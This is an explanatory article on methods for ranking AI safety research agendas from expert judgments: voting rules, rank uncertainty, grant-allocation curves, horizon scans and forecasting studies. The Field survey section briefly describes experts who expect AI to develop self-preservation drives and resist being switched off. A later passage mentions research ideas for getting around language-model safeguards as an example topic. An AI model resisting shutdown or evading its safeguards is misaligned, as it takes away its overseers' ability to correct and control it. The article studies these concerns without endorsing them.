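Theory wins on the mean because of expert 4, without whom it would come last. Evaluations win on the median, which is unaffected by how far the two lowest scores fall below 6. Monitoring wins the Borda count because it is everyone's second choice. Interpretability wins every head-to-head majority vote because three of the five experts rank it first, although the other two rank it last.

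The mean is the right rule for a funder who wants the most benefit on average, but only if the scores measure benefit on a common scale, which they rarely do. If they did, expert 4's enthusiasm should count in full. The Borda count is safer when expert 4 may just use the ends of the scale more than the others, though it discards any real difference in strength of opinion.

Majority comparison can also fail to produce a winner, even when each expert's ranking is consistent. Suppose one expert ranks monitoring first, interpretability second and oversight third. A second ranks them interpretability, oversight, monitoring, and a third ranks them oversight, monitoring, interpretability. Two of the three experts prefer monitoring to interpretability, two prefer interpretability to oversight, and two prefer oversight to monitoring, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

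### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Suppose two or more experts rank at least three agendas, and a rule must turn any possible set of their rankings into one group ranking without cycles. Arrow considered three further requirements:

- **Unanimity:** if every expert prefers one agenda to another, so does the group.
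- **Independence:** the group's order of two agendas depends only on how each expert orders those two, whatever else is on the list.
- **No dictator:** no single expert's ranking always decides the group's.

No rule can meet all three. The Borda count violates independence, as the example shows. Theory and evaluations have the fewest points. If the organisers drop them, interpretability beats monitoring by three points to two and the winner changes. Majority comparison satisfies independence but sometimes produces a cycle.

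Which agendas are on the list can affect how they rank, which is another reason to merge duplicates and close the list before anyone votes. Organisers should also choose the rule in advance, because someone who chooses it after seeing the answers can choose which agenda wins. Publishing the results under a second rule takes almost no extra work. An agenda that ranks near the top under both rules is a safer choice than theory in the example, which comes first on the mean and last on the Borda count.

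Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of each expert's preferences. Mean ratings avoid this problem only if a 7 from Ana means the same as a 7 from Ben, which the corrections for scale use can't guarantee. The theorem also assumes that experts answer honestly. In the example, expert 3 could make interpretability win under the Borda count by moving monitoring from second place to last. An expert can distort the mean in a similar way by giving a single 0, so a funder should be cautious about either rule if experts stand to gain from the result.

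### How certain a rank is

A ranking hides how close the scores are. First and second place are one rank apart whether their scores differ by two points or by 0.02. Bootstrapping can help by showing how uncertain each rank is. With a panel of 50 experts, the analyst draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the ranking, and does this 1,000 times. If interpretability ranks between third and 14th in 95% of the draws, that range is its 95% interval. But when two agendas are nearly tied, the interval can be too narrow, because any lead that one gained by chance in the original panel carries over into the draws.

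*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) presents a ranking method that accounts for near-ties. For each agenda, the analyst uses differences in scores, rather than ranks, to count how many others are clearly better and how many clearly worse, after allowing for the number of comparisons. If three of 40 agendas are clearly better and ten are clearly worse, the agenda's rank lies between 4th and 30th. *csranks* (2024) describes a software package for these calculations.

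The resulting ranges can be wide even when reliability is high. In the invented survey, suppose all 50 experts rate all 40 agendas, random error has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the average ratings are evenly spaced from 2.7 to 4.2. Reliability would be about 0.92. The difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.18. Because each agenda is compared with 39 others, a cautious analyst would require a gap of 0.58 points to call one agenda better than another. The top agenda would then clearly beat 24 others, so it could rank anywhere from 1st to 16th. The agenda in 20th place could rank anywhere from 5th to 35th.

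Mogstad and colleagues found the same contrast in real rankings. Accounting for uncertainty did little to change which countries ranked highest and lowest on school tests. The ranges of plausible ranks were also small when they ranked the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States by how far children rise above their parents' position. But they learned much less from the rankings once they included every commuting zone or compared counties or census tracts. Splitting AI safety into 105 narrow areas with a few ratings each carries the same risk, so a funder may learn more from 20 broader ones.

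### How many experts the child health method needs

Health researchers have studied this kind of stability for the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. A panel of 15 experts developed it over 12 meetings between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank support, according to *A review of the first 50 applications of the CHNRI method*. *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health*, an application in Afghanistan, follows the standard steps:

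1. A small working group sets the scope and the criteria.
2. A large group of experts proposes research questions.
3. The organisers merge the proposals into one list, and the experts score each question on every criterion.
4. The organisers calculate a priority score and a measure of agreement for each question, then rank the questions.

Merging can shorten the list of ideas considerably. For *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015*, the organisers reduced more than 500 ideas to 158 questions, which 45 experts then scored on five criteria.

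In the newborn-health survey described earlier, samples of 55 experts typically matched 15 of the full panel's top 20 ideas. Yoshida and colleagues count that much overlap as stable. A funder who supports the top 20 can therefore expect about five of them to depend on who took part. More experts of the same kind would help only slightly, since random samples of 90 typically matched 16.

The choice of experts may matter more. Researchers and other participants, such as policymakers and health practitioners, shared ten of their top 20 ideas. Experts in high-income countries and those in low- and middle-income countries shared eight. Chance accounts for part of these gaps, because two separate groups differ from each other more than either differs from the panel it came from. By a rough calculation from the published samples, random groups of the same sizes would share about 12 or 13. So the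 difference between researchers and others could be mostly chance, but the difference between richer and poorer countries is harder to explain that way.

Experts in low- and middle-income countries also scored ideas higher, with a median of 54 versus 32 for potential impact and 72 versus 48 for equity. But greater general optimism can't explain why the top 20 differ, because it would raise every idea's score together.

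### When an average hides two camps

A mean of 3 can come from a panel in which everyone is lukewarm or from one in which half the experts answer 1 and half answer 5. The agenda would get the same rank either way, but a funder might reject it in the first case and pay for a trial in the second.

AI experts may be divided in this way about the risks themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning and describes two outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool, believe people can switch off a misbehaving system, and think others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the second see AI as an agent that may develop its own drives, such as self-preservation, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table shows average agreement,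 from 1 to 5, with three of the nine statements.

| Statement | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

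The overall averages are close to the academics' answers because academics made up two thirds of the sample and safety researchers only 9%. If the three groups counted equally, average agreement that the risks are overstated would fall from 3.13, just above neutral, to 2.80, just below it. A panel's make-up can therefore change whether it appears to agree or disagree with a claim.

The averages for safety researchers are shaky, however. All nine averages are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also belonged to a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

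Field's evidence for two distinct camps is also weaker than it looks, because it consists mainly of correlations between beliefs. For example, people who call AI a tool also tend to think they can switch it off. A smooth spectrum from unconcerned to very concerned, with most people in the middle, would produce the same correlations. To find camps, an analyst has to group the people and check whether few of them fall in between. The standard deviations of 1.03 to 1.32 rule out an even split between the two ends of the scale, which would give a standard deviation of 2. They don't rule out milder camps at 2 and 4, which would give a standard deviation of 1.

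The survey doesn't justify treating one camp as simply less informed. The least concerned respondents knew the least about safety concepts, but safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with machine-learning concepts. We also can't tell from the survey whether concern or knowledge of safety came first, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Measures of agreement don't reliably reveal camps either. The usual CHNRI measure is the share of experts who gave the most common answer. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a survey of 42 experts, uses a version based on entropy that takes every answer into account. It equals 1 if all experts agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers, whether those are "yes" and "no" or "yes" and "undecided", so it doesn't distinguish opposition from indecision. The survey also looked for clusters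 of experts and found none.

If the published distributions of answers have two peaks, or if groups chosen in advance differ by more than chance would explain, separate rankings for each group are more useful than one combined ranking. The report can then list the agendas that both groups rank highly and those that only one does. With 50 experts, groups found by clustering the answers are less trustworthy than groups chosen in advance, because clustering software told to find two groups will split even a panel with no real subgroups.

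### Allocating money instead of ranking

A funder doesn't have to resolve such splits by averaging. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, lets its evaluators direct money separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.33 million in grants from a round with 12 evaluators, called recommenders. The S-process, short for "simulation process", works in these steps:

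1. Each recommender studies the applications and draws a curve for each one, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In a simple version, three numbers define the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money becomes useless, and how sharply the line between them bends.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications, especially those on which they disagree most, and revise their curves.
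3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which express how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software hands out the budget in small steps, for example $1,000 at a time. Each step goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, who passes it to the application with the highest value on that recommender's own curves.
5. The values fall as the money flows, and the software repeats the step until it has spent the budget.
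6. The funder makes final adjustments.

Leniency has no effect in this system. If Ben doubles all his numbers, his favourite use of the next dollar stays the same, and the funder's curves still determine how much money he directs.

The process also favors enthusiasm over broad support. Suppose Ana and Ben direct $2 million each. For Ana, the first million for theory is worth 10 points and the second 8, while security is worth nothing. Ben scores theory and security the other way around. Both think the first million for evaluations is worth 7 and the second 5. Ana spends everything on theory and Ben everything on security, so evaluations get nothing.

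If their curves are averaged instead, the first million for evaluations is worth 7 points and the second 5, while the first million for either theory or security is worth 5 and the second 4. Two of the $4 million then go to evaluations, and one each to theory and security. By their own figures, Ana and Ben each get 10 + 7 + 5 = 22 points instead of 18, so both should prefer this outcome. Separate budgets can thus leave a shared second choice unfunded even though everyone would gain from funding it.

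The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges the first part of this trade-off in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which says the system generally favors what "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". The fund has since added a simulated recommender that uses the average of the recommenders' curves. In 2025 this simulated recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

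The two approaches can lead to very different grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a recommendation of $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from the three recommenders in the "freedom" track and nothing came from the simulated average. FAR AI, another safety research group, received $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the average. A zero from the average doesn't necessarily mean a low opinion of the group, because others may already have funded it enough that the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

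Unlike a single ranking, curves can also show how to spend the next $5 million and the $10 million after that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates both. With $5 million more, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would get $780,000, and METR, which tests what AI models can do, would get $220,000. With $15 million more, SecureBio would get $950,000 and METR $1.21 million. The $15 million simulation is less certain because the funder's curves ended at $5 million and the fund had to extrapolate.

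The curves also introduce errors. Suppose a recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $200,000, and the budget runs out when the next dollar is worth 7. The applicant gets $60,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use up to $400,000, it gets $120,000, even though its best project is no better. Applicants therefore have a reason to ask for too much, and the amount they request may anchor the recommender's estimate.

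The outcome also depends heavily on whom the funder trusts. The fund had expected the three recommenders in the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million. Because the panel has 12 recommenders and a few of the shares are large, one change in its membership could move millions of dollars.

The fund uses the process for organisations, but a funder could use it for research agendas. To draw curves for 40 agendas, each expert would have to give 120 numbers, compared with 80 ratings for importance and tractability, and the numbers are harder to give than the ratings. It would be more practical to ask for ratings first and then have experts draw curves only for the ten agendas nearest the funding line, which would take 30 numbers per expert. An extra entry for saving the money until next year would let experts say that none of the ten deserves funding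 yet.

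## Whether priority lists turn out to be right

However a ranking is produced, a funder needs the agendas near the top to do more good per dollar than those further down. This is hard to check, because agendas without funding leave few results to compare. Publishing the ranking makes the comparison harder, because researchers and other funders may move to the top agenda simply for its rank. If research prevents a kind of accident, people may also conclude later that the danger was never serious and that the research achieved little.

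Most attempts to check a list therefore use a substitute measure, such as whether a topic grew or how many people went on to study it. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests how well language models anticipate a research community's next topics, warns that closely matching those topics doesn't imply better research. A proposal that matches none of them could be a valuable direction the community missed.

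### Conservation horizon scans

Conservation scientists have been setting priorities long enough to look back on the results. *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation* distinguishes two kinds of exercise. In one, participants pick the research questions that matter most for policy. In the other, called horizon scanning, they look for emerging issues that get little attention but could have serious effects.

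The best-known horizon scan covers the whole world and has appeared every year since 2009. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe its method, a variant of Delphi with about 25 experts:

1. Over several months, each expert searches papers, reports and conferences, then anonymously submits two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important.
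2. Everyone scores all the issues anonymously, and the organisers keep about twice as many as they plan to publish.
3. Each expert investigates about five issues that other people proposed, usually outside their own speciality, so that they have fewer preconceptions.
4. The group discusses every issue at a workshop without knowing who proposed it. Everyone then scores the issues again, and the organisers publish the top 15.

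The panel for *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues* cut 97 topics to 15. In *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019), the organisers put their total budget at only £9,000 a year.

*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) added safeguards. Each of the 14 participants gave each of 51 issues a different score out of 1,000, and the organisers converted each participant's scores to ranks so that severe and lenient scorers had equal influence. The participants did not see the first ranking before the discussion, so it could not anchor their views. Two "cynics" examined each shortlisted issue critically.

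*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 topics from the first global scan. Five appeared to have had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. In total, 11 of the 15 (73%) had at least moderate effects. Twelve conservation organisations had also become more aware of most of the topics and more involved in them.

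This record looks good, but the team was judging its own scan, and it relied on scientific literature and news media, which measure attention better than they measure effects on wildlife. The scans themselves may also have caused some of that attention, since *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019* states that its purpose includes attracting more research and policy attention to the topics.

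A success rate of 73% also means little without the rate for the topics the panel rejected. Experts proposed those topics too because they expected them to matter, and perhaps 60% of them also grew. The organisers could easily find out in 2031 by asking people who don't know which topics appeared in the 2021 scan to assess all 97. Comparing the topics just above the cut with those just below it would help show how much publication itself matters, because the panel thought these topics about equally promising. Each scan has only a few such topics, so the comparison would have to combine scans from many years.

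The organisers have the impression that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, succeed more often than vague ones. Vague issues are also harder to judge. "Interpretability will matter more" would fit almost any future, whereas "by 2030, two AI companies will have delayed a release because of an interpretability result" could turn out to be false. Even if that forecast came true, it would not show that interpretability was the best use of the money.

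### One hundred questions, ten years later

The best-studied list of research questions comes from a 2008 workshop. Conservation scientists and practitioners, mostly from institutions in western Europe and North America, discussed and voted to choose the 100 questions whose answers would do most for biodiversity. Wintle and Kennicutt's chapter describes a similar but larger exercise, in which 75 people cut about 1,000 questions on Antarctic science to 80. A follow-up project examined the technology, access and money the research would need, which most lists of questions leave out.

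In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues measured research effort by counting review articles published since 2009, and estimated an average of 53 relevant reviews per question. To measure the questions' relevance, they asked 222 conservation scientists and practitioners to each score ten random questions from 1 to 10, which gives about 22 scores per question.

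Relevance and effort had a correlation of 0.29, so researchers had studied the questions now considered most relevant only slightly more than the others. Jucker and colleagues identified 21 knowledge gaps, which are questions in the upper half for relevance but the lower half for effort. This count is a poor measure of how well the field followed the list, because half the questions will always be in the lower half for effort, however much research each one receives. If relevance and effort were unrelated, there would be about 25 gaps.

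The relevance scores are also hard to interpret because respondents gave higher scores to questions they knew more about. Questions about technological change scored lowest on both familiarity and relevance, although gene drives, drones and DNA sampling had become popular in conservation. Jucker and colleagues could not tell whether researchers work on the most pressing problems or come to see the problems they work on as pressing. A survey in 2036 that asked whether today's AI safety priorities had been right would face the same difficulty. More people would know the funded agendas, and they would probably rate those agendas higher.

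The list had some influence, or at least researchers found it useful to cite. Of the 229 papers that had cited it by July 2016, 70 did so to justify research on a particular topic, while 104 cited it only for a general statement about the importance of biodiversity. But a researcher can choose a topic first and look for a supporting citation later. Measuring the list's influence would require comparing its questions with similar ones that the workshop rejected.

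### How much a study could improve a decision

Health economists have a method that does not require waiting ten years. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a study could improve a decision, given what people know now. Suppose a decision-maker must choose an option *d*, and its value *V* depends on an unknown fact *s*. The expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = E[max over *d* of *V*(*d*, *s*)] − max over *d* of E[*V*(*d*, *s*)]

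where E means the average over everything that *s* might turn out to be. The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns *s* before choosing, and the second is the best average result without learning it.

Suppose a new treatment gains 100 units of health with probability 0.6 and loses 80 with probability 0.4. Adopting it now gains 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 units on average, compared with 0 from not adopting it. If the health service knew the outcome first, it would adopt the treatment only when it works, gaining 0.6 × 100 = 60 units on average. Knowing the outcome is therefore worth 60 − 28 = 32 units, and no study of this treatment can be worth more.

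Real studies are worth less because they can be wrong. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, is worth 13.6. If its accuracy is below about 65%, it is worth nothing, because adopting the treatment would still be the better choice after a negative result.

This can produce a very different order from ranking by importance. Suppose a second treatment gains 1,000 units with probability 0.99 and loses 80 with probability 0.01. Experts would probably call it far more important than the first, but perfect information about it is worth only 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, because the health service should almost certainly adopt it anyway. In 2006, the health economists Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher described two British pilots that used the method to set research priorities, one for the national health technology assessment programme and one for NICE, which advises the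 health service on treatments.

To use the method for AI safety, a funder would need to specify the decision that the research could change, the probability of each possible finding, and the benefits and harms of each choice in a common unit. Dangerous-capability evaluations fit best, because a company can use their results to decide whether to release a model. Model-weight security and much of alignment theory fit badly, because they mainly aim to create new options, such as a stronger defence, and EVPI only measures the value of choosing better among existing options.

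The method can still help with the funder's own decisions. Suppose a $10 million interpretability programme would produce benefits worth $30 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Ana gives it a 30% chance of working and Ben gives it 60%. Ana would reject it because she expects an average loss of $1 million, while Ben would fund it because he expects an average gain of $8 million. Knowing whether the programme would work before deciding would be worth $6 million by Ana's estimate and $4 million by Ben's. So despite their disagreement, both should support a cheap pilot study if it would be informative enough.

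The answer is only as accurate as the probabilities, which still have to come from experts. If Ben were overconfident and put the chance of success at 95%, the information would seem worth only $0.5 million. Overconfidence therefore makes research that could reveal it look less valuable.

### Predicting which AI idea works better

AI research offers more direct tests, because many experiments take days or weeks and produce a score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ideas from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting around a language model's safeguards, and the one that had won on more benchmarks counted as better. Experts in natural language processing judged which idea was better in 45 of the pairs, using descriptions without results. Five experts judged each pair, and each judgment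 took about nine minutes.

The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, no better than a coin toss. The 95% interval runs from about 34% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill, but not much. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each of the five topics after seeing the answers, and this group scored 60.0%. That isn't evidence of skill either, because if five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

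The experts also barely agreed with each other. An expert's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time. The 75.1% figure implies that any two experts agreed on between 55% and 63% of the pairs.

GPT-4.1 did better after Wen and colleagues trained it on the results of 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585, while untrained models of the time did about as well as chance. It was also right on 63.6% of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, though that sample is too small to rule out luck.

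Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar benefit from training. Their small trained model was right on 77.1% of pairs of ideas, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without this training. Their main test is easier than a real forecast because the training examples included other ideas from the same benchmarks and years.

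Recent results from the same project also seem to help. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier experiments in each run and their scores. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

Nobody could train a model this way to rank whole agendas, because there aren't thousands of past agendas with known results. These studies also don't show that experts can't rank agendas. Both ideas in a pair had looked good enough for someone to test, and telling two plausible methods apart may be harder than telling a promising field from a hopeless one. But the experts had an advantage over a funder's panel, because each question was narrow and had a definite answer.

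### Scores before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that reviewers had already scored. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it, so they could not pick only the ideas that looked best. They were not told whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, had written the idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

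| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI-generated ideas scored higher than human ideas on every criterion before they were carried out, and lower on every criterion afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the later gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is statistically significant. A funder who relied on the first scores would have favored the AI ideas and gained nothing by it. More reviewers would not have helped, because the error affected the AI ideas as a group.

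The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the fall. Before the work, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Changes to the plans explain little of the fall. The researchers replaced expensive human evaluations with automatic ones in six AI projects, but leaving out those projects didn't change the conclusion.

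Within each group, the first scores were also weak predictors of which ideas would do well. For overall scores, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Unreliable scoring explains some of this weakness. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.2 and four reviewers score each idea in each round, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if the work didn't change the ideas' quality. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate correlation, with a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ideas.

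*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) applied a similar design to language models. Six models, working alone or in teams, read recent papers, proposed five small experiments for each paper and ranked them. Separate copies of two of these models then attempted all 415 experiments. The top-ranked experiment was judged the most valuable of the five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the model had written down first did about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, interval −8 to 15). Language models also judged the experiments' value, and no humans ranked the same experiments for comparison.

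A funder could copy the main feature of both designs by supporting a few low-ranked projects, chosen at random, alongside its top-ranked ones. It would then see how some of the projects it would normally reject turn out. But a study needs about 85 finished projects, twice as many as Si and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and results. A funder could reach that number with small projects over several years, but a list of 40 agendas would be too short even if it funded every one.
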